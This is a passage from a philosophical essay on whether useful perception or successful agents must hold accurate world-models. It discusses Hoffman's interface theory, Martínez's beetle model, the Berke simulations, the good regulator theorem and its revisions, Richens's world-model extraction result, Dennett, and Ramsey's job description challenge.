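Part of the proof is straightforward. By definition, the fitness-only strategy favours the sensory state with the highest expected payoff, so no other first choice can beat it. Domination can fail only if both strategies favour the same sensory state. In a 2017 draft, Prakash and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting pairs of sensory states, which treats the two choices as independent even though both depend on the same fitness function. Suppose there are ten sensory states and each can come from only one world state. The best guess about the world state is then always right and the strategies always agree, so fitness-only never dominates, although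 the formula gives domination a probability of at least 7/9. In the draft's general setting, the world is continuous, so many world states have to share a sensory state. The strategies will still tend to agree if the world states that share a sensory state have similar payoffs.

### When one cue is not enough

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez rebuilt the model behind Hoffman's evolutionary argument. A producer (the system that makes the representation) detects a cue with a value between 0 and 1 and sends one of four ranked signals. The consumer compares the signals for three resources and takes the resource with the highest-ranked signal, breaking ties at random. A strategy is "realist" if a higher-ranked signal always means a higher cue value, and "interface" if it doesn't.

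If the payoff equals the cue, the best strategy is realist. Martínez then considers bananas that go from green to yellow to black, with a payoff that peaks in the middle. The best realist strategy earns 0.48 and the best interface strategy earns 0.67. The realist strategy does badly because the consumer always takes the highest-ranked signal, and so chooses black bananas over many that are still worth eating.

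The counterexample is a model of bark beetles, some species of which choose a host tree by both its odour and the colour of its bark, since neither is enough on its own. In the model, the best odour value is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones, which are equally common. The producer detects only the odour, and the consumer sees the colour. The best interface strategy scores 0.44. A realist strategy scores 0.66 when the consumer picks the lowest-ranked signal for dark bark and the highest for light bark. The realist strategy scores higher whenever the two best odour values differ by more than about 0.15.

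The producer can't work out how good a tree is from odour alone, so it does best to report the odour and let the consumer combine it with colour. Martínez calls such information synergistic because the two pieces are much more informative together than separately, like the forager's colour bit and odd rule. On this account, Hoffman's conclusion holds only for agents that act on a single cue, and even beetles and moths often combine several.

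Changing the frog's goal has the same effect as changing the bark. Suppose the frog also wants to feed, and its prey live only in the two less salty kinds of pool. Later in the year, it needs the two saltier kinds.

| How the frog sorts the amounts | Laying eggs (payoffs 0, 1, 1, 0) | Feeding (1, 1, 0, 0) | Later in the year (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low from high (1, 2 / 3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
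| Good from bad for eggs (2, 3 / 1, 4) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest from the rest (1 / 2, 3, 4) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| All four apart | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the frog does all three equally often, sorting low from high is the best it can do with two categories, although this is worthless for laying eggs.

### Many goals, one way of seeing

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this idea by simulating evolution. They point out that a stick looks the same to people whether they regard it as firewood, a weapon or a mast. They argue that if perception serves many goals but can't adjust to the current one, it should become more accurate.

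Each simulation had 1,000 agents and 11 amounts of a resource. An agent saw each amount as either red or green, and these colours stayed fixed for life. In each of 100 rounds, it chose among 2 to 11 resources. It knew the payoffs for the current task, worked out which colour was better on average, and took a resource of that colour. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of flipping. An agent counted as veridical if a single cutoff on the scale of amounts separated its reds from its greens. Only about 1% of the possible colour assignments meet this condition.

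In simulations by Berke and colleagues, veridical perceivers became the most common type in 8% of runs with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The tasks were drawn at random, so many were alike, and fewer were enough when they differed more. In another set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used just two tasks and varied how much the payoffs overlapped. Veridical perceivers won about 10% of the time when the tasks were nearly identical, 91% when the overlap was about a half, and every time when it was about a tenth.

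These perceivers are accurate only in a limited sense. Most of the winners with 2,000 tasks split the scale near the middle, so they could perceive only whether there was a lot of the resource or a little. The result also depends on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that an animal would otherwise have no reason to perceive the amount at all. They add that an animal able to perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote each dimension to one task, and so keep an interface.

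Hoffman's side had partly anticipated the issue. Berke and colleagues report that Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why more fitness functions should produce veridical perception, but left the question open until someone modelled it. The 2017 draft of the theorem also briefly discusses changing fitness functions, arguing that fitness-only keeps its advantage because both strategies face the same function at any given moment. That may be right for choices made with a fixed set of sensory states, but it doesn't establish which sensory states would evolve if the same ones had to serve every goal, which is what Berke and colleagues tested.

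In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023) reply to Berke and colleagues that it is a mistake to assume an agent always maps a stimulus to the same percept. Someone stroking a kitten has a visual percept and a tactile percept of the kitten at once, and a change of goal can direct attention to a different object and bring out more detail. On their view, we handle our countless payoff functions by grouping them into thousands of objects, not by seeing the truth.

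Having several senses weakens the assumption of a single fixed map. But the visual and tactile maps can each stay fixed while goals change, and Hoffman and colleagues allow that the grouping may proceed independently of a person's goals. The kitten then resembles an animal that perceives along several dimensions, a case Berke and colleagues had already discussed. Whether an interface would survive depends on how the number of maps compares with the number and variety of goals, and the kitten example doesn't show how they compare. *Interfacing consciousness* (Prentner and Hoffman, 2024) restates the theory without discussing Martínez's beetles or these simulations.

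### Being right and doing well

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge objects to any explanation of accuracy in terms of biological success. A perception is accurate if things are as it represents them, while a trait succeeds biologically if it contributes to survival and reproduction, so an animal can meet one standard and fail the other. Burge was mainly arguing against attempts to derive what a perception represents from its biological function, but his objection also applies to theories that replace accuracy with usefulness. Such a theory may correctly explain why an animal survives, but it doesn't answer whether the animal sees things as they are. Pragmatists who define truth as what works would reject this distinction between accuracy and success.

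Hoffman also denies that percepts represent fitness veridically. In a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, which appears in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he calls them "satisficing solutions", meaning ones that are good enough to beat the competition. But we can't call a percept inaccurate without knowing what it represents. Male jewel beetles of one Australian species try to mate with brown beer bottles, and Hoffman takes this to show that their perception isn't veridical. Cohen, as Martínez reports, suggests that the beetle may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface.

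Prakash, Fields and colleagues reply that we can detect an error without knowing the content. For example, an error-correcting code can reveal that a message was corrupted even if nobody knows what the message means. This works because the sender and receiver agreed in advance on which strings of symbols were allowed, which sets the standard of correctness. No such agreement exists between the beetle and the bottle, so someone has to argue for a standard.

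Usefulness and accuracy can diverge widely when false alarms do little harm. Suppose a population of deer hears 10,000 rustles, 100 of them from predators. A deer loses 1 unit by running away, which always works, and 1,000 by staying put when there is a predator. The deer have an alarm that goes off for 99 of the predators and 990 of the 9,900 harmless rustles. If the alarm means that a predator is there, it is false ten times out of eleven. Yet deer that run only when it goes off lose 1,089 units from running and 1,000 from the predator they miss, or 2,089 in total. They would lose 10,000 by running from every rustle and 100,000 by never running.

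A stricter alarm goes off for 60 predators and only 10 harmless rustles, so six out of seven of its alarms are true. It classifies 99.5% of all rustles correctly, compared with about 90% for the jumpy alarm. But deer that trust it miss 40 predators and lose 40,070 units. They would do better to run from every rustle, so the more accurate alarm is useless to them.

We could avoid calling the jumpy alarm false by taking it to mean something like "there is enough danger to make running worthwhile", which would be true every time. But if we always choose the content that makes useful behaviour correct, we can no longer describe a deer as mistaken but prudent when it runs from the wind. This problem is especially acute for Hoffman's interface theory. In their 2015 reply to their critics, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash propose redefining an illusion as a perception that fails to guide adaptive behaviour.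 By that standard, a deer that runs from the wind under a good alarm policy may not be under an illusion.

The jumpy alarm is useful because it carries information, not because some of its alarms are false. The chance of a predator is 1% for any given rustle and 9% when the alarm goes off. With a perfect alarm, the deer would lose only 100 units. A commenter in Leiter Reports (2019) describes a similar example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A prey animal perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. An animal that perceived the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would do just as well, so the error helps only if the animal can't change the distance at which it flees. The commenter also mentions a 2019 paper by Adrienne Prettyman on real cases, in which systematic errors in human spatial vision improve our ability to tell things apart.

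### Which structure, for which goals

A useful code has to carry information about whatever the agent's goals depend on, but it can organise that information in different ways. To do as well as possible at both laying eggs and feeding, the frog needs to tell all four amounts of salt apart. It could register them as K, B, T and F, in no particular order, and learn by rote what to do about each. For those two goals, this code would be as useful as an ordered scale.

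Order becomes useful when an agent has to merge some states. The simulated agents had only two colours for 11 amounts. The winners preserved order because neighbouring amounts had similar payoffs in most tasks, so grouping neighbours lost the least. An ordered scale also helps with new cases. If payoffs change smoothly, a frog that has tried amounts 2 and 4 can guess that the payoff for 3 will fall in between. It couldn't make that guess from its labels if it had stored the amounts as K, B, T and F.

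Usefulness therefore favours accuracy about relations, such as more and less or near and far. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that perception is an interface but argues that it can still be truthful about relations, and that evolution should favour this. A frog can correctly rank pools by saltiness without representing what salt is.

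These models show that whether a useful model must be accurate depends on the agent's range of goals. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory may suit a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one goal for its ball of dung. A person who might burn a stick, fight with it or sail with it needs to perceive its length, weight and stiffness, because no single ranking of sticks from good to bad will serve all three uses. The models can't show whether space and time themselves belong to the interface, because each starts with a world that has some structure, such as a scale of amounts, and tests whether perceivers preserve it.

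## Does success at a task show that an agent has a model?

An agent with many goals does best with a model that gets the relations among things right, but this doesn't show that every agent that does well has a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing anything. Others have tried to prove that success alone implies having a model. If such a proof worked, we could establish that a rat or a network has a world-model just by watching it perform.

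### Good regulators

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to show that success at a task implies having a model. In the paper, a regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. One example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot, so the hunter has to adjust the aim to get the same outcome, a hit.

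Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the entropy H(Z) is as low as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a mapping from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each state. They considered a regulator with such a mapping to be a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival.

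A greenhouse example shows how the proof works. Suppose the weather outside is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time. The greenhouse reaches the right temperature if its regulator runs a heater in cold weather, a fan in hot weather, and neither in mild weather. If the regulator instead tosses a coin in cold weather to decide whether to run the heater, the greenhouse is too cold one time in six and at the right temperature otherwise, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one always lowers the entropy, which falls to zero if the regulator always runs the heater in cold weather.

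Any regulator can make the same improvement if its actions in a given state sometimes lead to different outcomes. So a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible brings about only one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity, and without it the regulator takes only one action in each state.

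This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some of the most successful regulators aren't models, though all of those are unnecessarily complex. A bigger problem is that a regulator needs very little to count as a model. If the greenhouse had walls so thick that the weather made no difference inside, the best and simplest regulator would always do nothing. Doing nothing assigns one action to each state, so this regulator counts as a "model" of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this point about constant regulators and questions whether the theorem is really about models. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that regulates very well by the entropy measure because it reliably holds a room at 350°F.

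*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to S, as if it knew the system perfectly. A device that only copied S to its output would also count as a model. If the regulator must instead work from evidence that determines S, the theorem shows only that it behaves like a regulator that first reconstructs S and then acts on it, even though it need not reconstruct S internally.

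Conant and Ashby survey the many things that mathematicians mean by "isomorphism" and warn that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim true, including the one in their title.

Control theorists have a stricter result called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to hold a platform perfectly still on a regular swell, a controller needs a part that oscillates at the frequency of the swell. This is a more substantial model than a mapping from weather to heaters, but the result requires perfect control and a known class of disturbances. *The Algorithmic Regulator* treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs, and claims that if regulation succeeds, the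 two share algorithmic information. The regulator would then carry information about the world, but that alone would not mean that it has a model and uses it.

### Storing information for an unknown task

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator first receives data X about the system and stores a summary M in memory. Later it receives data Y, which determine the "game" it has to play, meaning which actions lead to which payoffs. It then acts using only M and Y.

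Wentworth argues that M must match the regulator's posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state of the system given X. The argument requires that the regulator chooses optimally, needs information from X after X is no longer available, and stores as little information as it can. It also requires that for any two different posteriors, the best strategy differs in some game.

The forager from earlier shows why the last condition matters. Suppose its evidence makes one fruit 90% likely to be edible and another 60% likely. If it gains 1 point for eating an edible fruit and loses 1 for eating a toxic one, it should eat both, so it needn't remember the difference. But suppose it may later learn that a toxic fruit loses it 3 points. Eating the first fruit would then gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, while eating the second would lose 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. A forager that doesn't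 yet know the stakes therefore has to store the difference. If the stakes could take any value, it would have to store the exact probabilities. It has no reason to store anything else, because if two sets of data yield the same probabilities, the same choice is best in every game.

Wentworth's argument comes closer than the 1970 theorem to showing that a regulator uses a model. The early data can affect the action only through the memory, and any two different memory states should lead to different actions in at least one game. But Wentworth builds this route into the set-up, so we can't use the argument to determine whether a given brain or network has such a route.

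The match between memory and posterior is also only one-to-one, so the forager could record 90% as K and 60% as B, as long as it responded correctly to each label. The match can fail if the agent has spare memory, since it might store the raw data instead, or if it chooses even slightly worse than optimally, since it might ignore some differences between posteriors.

### A thermostat's beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what having a model means. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change as a reasonable person's would.

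Their agent has a set of internal states, and its current state determines its action. The environment responds by changing its own state and sending a sensor reading, which may change the agent's state. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the good set. Success may depend on a room's temperature, for example, or on an animal's own body temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

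Suppose a thermostat has two states, heating and off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then reports "warm" at 21 degrees or more, which turns the heating off, or "cool" at 19 or less, which turns it on. Between those temperatures it reports nothing, and the thermostat stays in the same state. If the good set is every combination of thermostat state and temperature with a temperature from 19 to 21, the regulating set has four members: heating at 19, heating at 20, off at 21, and off at 20. The system cycles through these four in that order forever.

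Virgo and colleagues turn a regulating set into beliefs with a belief map:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in the regulating set }

Here x is a state of the agent and y is a state of the environment. We attribute to an agent in state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). In our example, a thermostat that is heating "believes" the temperature is 19 or 20, and one that is off "believes" the temperature is 20 or 21.

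The beliefs attributed to the thermostat change sensibly. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and the heating was on would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then reported nothing, they could conclude that it was 20. The thermostat stays in its heating state, with the attributed belief "19 or 20", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way. The beliefs can also be false: if sunshine brings the room to 21 while the thermostat is heating, the attributed belief is still "19 or 20", and the room overshoots to 22.

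Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when the corresponding beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof mostly translates conditions on the system into conditions on the agent's beliefs. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, and the regulating set lies within the good set exactly when the agent, given its beliefs, always takes its goal to be satisfied.

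So the theorem doesn't need to assume simplicity or perfect information, but it is this general because the observer redescribes the system's success as belief. The beliefs can't explain why the thermostat works, because the observer derives them from the fact that it works. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that their models arise from a system's dynamics "rather than being invoked to explain them".

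The paper illustrates the limits of the theorem with a doorstop, which has only one state and achieves its goal by being there. The theorem applies to the doorstop, so an observer can attribute to it a belief about the door, and this belief may be as complicated as the observer likes. But the belief never changes, because the doorstop has no other state to which the observer could attach a different belief. A detective, at the other extreme, looks for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective change with what the detective finds out, and we would expect them to match what the detective knows about the case.

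Mutual information is one rough way to place systems between these extremes. As our thermostat goes through its cycle, its state carries half a bit of information about the temperature, while the doorstop's single state carries none about the door.

Virgo and colleagues say that before attributing a model, an observer must decide which system is the agent and where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it achieves this. The last choice matters because a good set can contain several regulating sets. If we take the thermostat's goal to be 18 to 22 degrees, the largest regulating set has eight members, and the beliefs we attribute to the thermostat become vaguer.

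| The thermostat is | Belief if the goal is 19 to 21 | Belief if the goal is 18 to 22, with the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| heating | 19 or 20 | 18, 19, 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | 19, 20, 21 or 22 |

The original four combinations are also a regulating set for the wider goal, so an observer who chose that goal could still attribute the narrower beliefs. The thermostat is the same under each interpretation. Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as scoring interpretations numerically or fixing an organism's good set as all the states in which it still exists, but they haven't yet worked these out.

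### Extracting a world-model from choices

Keeping one outcome steady may not require much knowledge of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to recover a model of the environment from the choices of agents that can pursue many different goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. P_ss′(a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues define a world-model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

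The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine, which takes a series of steps, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

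The only assumption about the agent is that it is competent, regardless of how it works inside or how it learned. For every goal up to a depth of *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. This is a regret bound, and δ is the maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

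As an example of the extraction, consider the path that leads our forager to a northern clearing with probability 0.8. We ask the forager to walk the path ten times, returning to the start each time, and to choose one of two goals: reaching the clearing at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the forager's first move shows which one it has chosen.

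The chance of reaching the northern clearing at most 7 times is 32%, and at most 8 times is 62%. A perfect forager therefore chooses "more than *r*" for every *r* up to 7, and "at most *r*" from 8 onward. Anyone who observes this switch can infer that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 walks the switch comes at 80, which narrows the range to about 0.794 to 0.804. Doing the same for every state, action and result yields a model of the whole environment.

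An imperfect forager may switch in the wrong place, but it can't be far wrong. When *r* is 8, the worse option has only 60% of the better option's chance of success, so a forager with a δ of 0.3 must still choose correctly. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.8 and a δ of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.20 at a depth of 10 and 0.06 at a depth of 100. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.06 if the bound holds for goals with a depth of 1,000. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much looser for rare events. With a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 100, the estimate for a transition with a probability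 of 0.001 could be off by nearly 0.005, or almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about unlikely events.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met a useful regret bound across all goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

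The result doesn't extend to agents with only immediate goals. Suppose a forager only ever has to reach the northern clearing in a single step, by one of two paths. It only needs to know which path is more likely to lead there. It will choose the same path whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.02 and 0.01, so we can't recover either number from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this sort need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

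Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment, and concludes that randomising doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the regret bound on every goal with a bound on average regret over a set of test goals. If such an agent can't see the full state of the environment, its memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions about the tests. Nayebi also shows that even a perfect set of transition probabilities doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, such as where the forager would have ended up on a particular occasion if it had taken the other path.

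Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never depend on. If the forager's goals never depend on the colour of fruit, its success can't show that it has a model of colour.

### Is the extracted model one that the agent consults?

Putnam's rock matched any sequence of fruit only because someone who already knew the sequence grouped the rock's states to fit. But Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and every environment that meets the assumptions, and its only input is the agent's policy, so the information about the environment must come from the agent.

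But a policy can contain this information even if the agent never consults a model. Imagine two foragers that face the choice about ten walks. One stores the number 0.8 and uses it to calculate which option is more likely to succeed. The other has a table with 11 entries, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The first eight entries read "more than" and the last three read "at most". Both foragers make the same choices, so the procedure extracts the same probability from both. However, no part of the second forager stores the probability or predicts anything about the path. The observer works out the probability by comparing entries that the forager only looks up one at a time.

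Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem shows that a competent agent's policy encodes a world-model, but not whether the agent plans with that model or uses it in any other way. Their paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models* (2025), but the theorem supports "contain" better than "need", if needing a model means working by means of one. It shows that an agent can't have a competent general policy without having the information in a world-model. The forager with the table has that information but doesn't use it as a model.

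We might reply that a table is practical only for a toy problem. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts, *r* can take 101 values for each probability, so a table for these simple choices alone would need 202,000 entries, and longer combinations of goals would need vastly more. An agent with limited memory that succeeds at goals it has never met can't be looking up every answer, so it must derive many answers from something they share.

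This is a good reason to expect some compression inside capable agents, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it doesn't show what the agent compresses. An agent could store transition probabilities and plan with them. It could also store how often each state follows another over long periods, or many rules of thumb that work for most goals. We would have to look inside the agent or interfere with its parts to find out which.

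### The intentional stance

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a further fact about whether an agent has a model. Virgo and colleagues' work is part of a line of research that formalises an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a system will do from its physical make-up or from what it is designed to do. We can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as having beliefs and goals, working out what it ought to believe in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves its goals given those beliefs. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

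In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gives an example similar to the doorstop. We could treat a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but we already knew that, so the strategy gives us no new predictive power and we have no reason to adopt it. Attributing beliefs to a person does help us make new predictions. If we overhear someone on the telephone agreeing to bring a guest home for dinner within the hour, we can predict that a car carrying two people will soon arrive at their house. To predict this from physics, we would have to calculate the movements of an enormous number of particles.

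In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are more than convenient fictions, because the patterns we use when we predict behavior from them are real. On his account, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, appear to move diagonally across the grid. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid far more quickly than someone who calculates every cell, but will make some errors when a glider hits something.

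We can apply Dennett's criterion to the agents in the theorem. A list of an agent's choices in the 202,000 simple cases takes 202,000 bits. If the agent always chooses the better option, we can replace the list with the 2,000 values of *r* at which it switches, which take about 13,300 bits. Those values are estimates of the transition probabilities, so attributing a world-model to the agent makes our description of its choices about 15 times shorter. By this criterion, the model is a real pattern in the agent's behaviour, even if the agent looks up every answer in a table.

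Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour. Each might predict well but make different errors, and there may be no deeper fact about which is right. A thermostat is a mild example. It "believes" the temperature is 19 or 20 on one interpretation and 18 to 21 on another, but the example is mild because both beliefs are true whenever the thermostat is in its cycle.

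Egan's deflationary account gives the observer a different role. As noted above, it lets theorists choose the content of a frog's visual state partly according to what they want to explain. This rests on a distinction between a computational theory and the gloss that theorists put on it. The theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which features of the normal environment make this helpful. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early filter picks out sharp changes in light intensity. The filter would compute the same function in a world where such changes came mostly from shadows, but it would be a poor guide to the edges of objects there.

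The theorist's further claim that the filter's output represents edges is the gloss. It connects the mathematics to the question that prompted the research, how people see objects. Egan doesn't regard the gloss as arbitrary, because it has to fit the mechanism and its surroundings. But it has no causal role in the mechanism, and a theorist with a different question might reasonably give a different gloss.

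If using a representation means acting on it in a way that depends on what it represents, and what it represents is partly up to theorists, then whether an agent uses a representation is partly up to them too. Egan can partly answer this by pointing out that the vehicles and the function they compute don't depend on anyone's interests. Her account may also be circular, since an observer who finds a gloss useful must presumably have goals and thoughts of their own.

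### Why some attributions work

A realist can grant that observers choose how to describe a system and still insist that they can't choose whether the description works. The detective's notes change when the evidence changes, but a doorstop has only one state, so it can't change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues agree that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system, though they hold that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

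Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, develops a version of this view for neuroscience. If we found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked, we would probably treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as performing logical operations. Richmond thinks this helps because it projects the structure of logic, which we understand, onto the causal structure of the computer, which we don't. It also gives us predictions to check. If we treat part of a circuit as an AND gate, its output should be 1 only when both inputs are 1.

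Richmond's real-life example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers take a pin-and-slot device inside it to represent an irregularity in the Moon's motion. That interpretation is accurate only if the states of the pin and slot correspond to the irregularity, however much an observer likes it. Richmond regards this as a realist account of why explanations that mention representations succeed, but leaves open whether the device represents the Moon in any stricter sense.

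Many philosophers want to settle that further question. Richmond quotes Robert Cummins, who in 1991 compared the notion of content in theories of the mind to a loan. Cummins thought that if nobody can eventually explain what representation is, the theories that rely on the notion are to that extent ill founded. Richmond replies that a concept can contribute to science without naming a special property, for instance by helping researchers find and describe a good model of a mechanism.

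Richmond's argument explains well why neuroscientists talk about representations. It is less helpful for the two foragers, because an observer can describe the choices of both with the same number, 0.8. To explain those choices, we also need to know whether anything inside the forager corresponds to that number. In the forager that calculates, one stored value affects all 11 choices, so if it drifted from 0.8 to 0.3, the forager would also choose "at most" for every *r* from 3 to 7. In the forager with the table, a fault in one entry would change only one choice.

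Dennett could treat these responses to damage as more behaviour, part of a larger pattern that distinguishes the foragers. A realist would say that this pattern exists because only one forager has a part that stores the probability and a process that reads it. On either view, we can't tell the two foragers apart by their success on the path.

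## What makes a stored model used and not merely present?

One way to tell the two foragers apart is to change the stored 0.8 and see whether their choices change. If they do, the stored number has effects, but a representation can have effects that don't depend on what it represents. Someone can burn a paper map for warmth, and soaking the map first would reduce the heat, but a map of a different moor on the same paper would burn just as well. A theory of use has to explain why navigating by the map counts as using it as a map while burning it doesn't.

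### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that cognitive science has mostly skipped this step. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres kept the stars in position as they circled the Earth. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks that representations helped explain thinking in theories that treat it as computation over symbols, but that researchers then carried the notion over to neural networks and other newer theories, where it mostly explains nothing.

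Ramsey argues that even a purely mechanical theory of a mental ability would need internal states that respond to particular inputs. On one popular understanding of representation, any such state represents the input it responds to, so the theory would count as representational. Ramsey takes this as a sign that something is badly wrong with that understanding, because whether minds use representations should be an open empirical question.

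In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin explains the challenge as specifying what a state has to do inside a system to function as a representation there. A theory of content doesn't meet the challenge by itself, because it may establish that a state is about temperature without establishing whether the system uses the state as a representation of temperature or only as a switch. Philosophers usually argue by analogy that a brain state functions as a representation if it works much as a map does, but not if it works as a battery does.

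Ramsey's main target is the detector, a state that reliably occurs when some condition holds, such as the firing of a cell in a frog's eye when a fly passes. He argues that a detector merely relays a cause. Facchin illustrates this with the firing pin of a gun. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has almost certainly pulled the trigger, so the pin's position carries information about the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this connection. But we can explain how a gun fires by describing how each part pushes the next, and saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing to that explanation. If the frog's cell only passes a signal from the eye toward the tongue, saying that it represents the fly seems to add nothing either.

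Ramsey contrasts detectors with internal models, using an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A car without a driver has to get through a winding course. The car contains a groove whose bends match those of the course. As the car moves forward, a pin travels along the groove, and the pin's side-to-side movements turn the wheels. For Ramsey, the groove functions as a map, although nothing in the car understands it.

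A car steered by a groove differs from one that has feelers on its bumpers and turns away whenever a feeler touches a wall. Both may get through the course, but only the car with feelers senses the walls. We could describe how the groove turns the other car's wheels without mentioning the course. But to explain why that car doesn't crash, we have to mention that the groove and the course have the same bends.

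### When success depends on the match

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn this observation into a general account in *Structural representations*. Maps and grooves have a structural correspondence with what they represent, meaning that relations among their parts match relations among the things represented. Such correspondences are very common, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski count only those that a system exploits, meaning those that are a cause of the system's success.

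The notion of a cause used here comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X and nothing else that independently affects Y would change Y. Here X is how closely the map matches the world, and Y is how well the user does.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a map's structure determines what its user does, but whether those actions succeed also depends on the surroundings. They are responding to the objection that the map's own structure may be the real cause of success, since we can change the match between map and world only by changing one of them.

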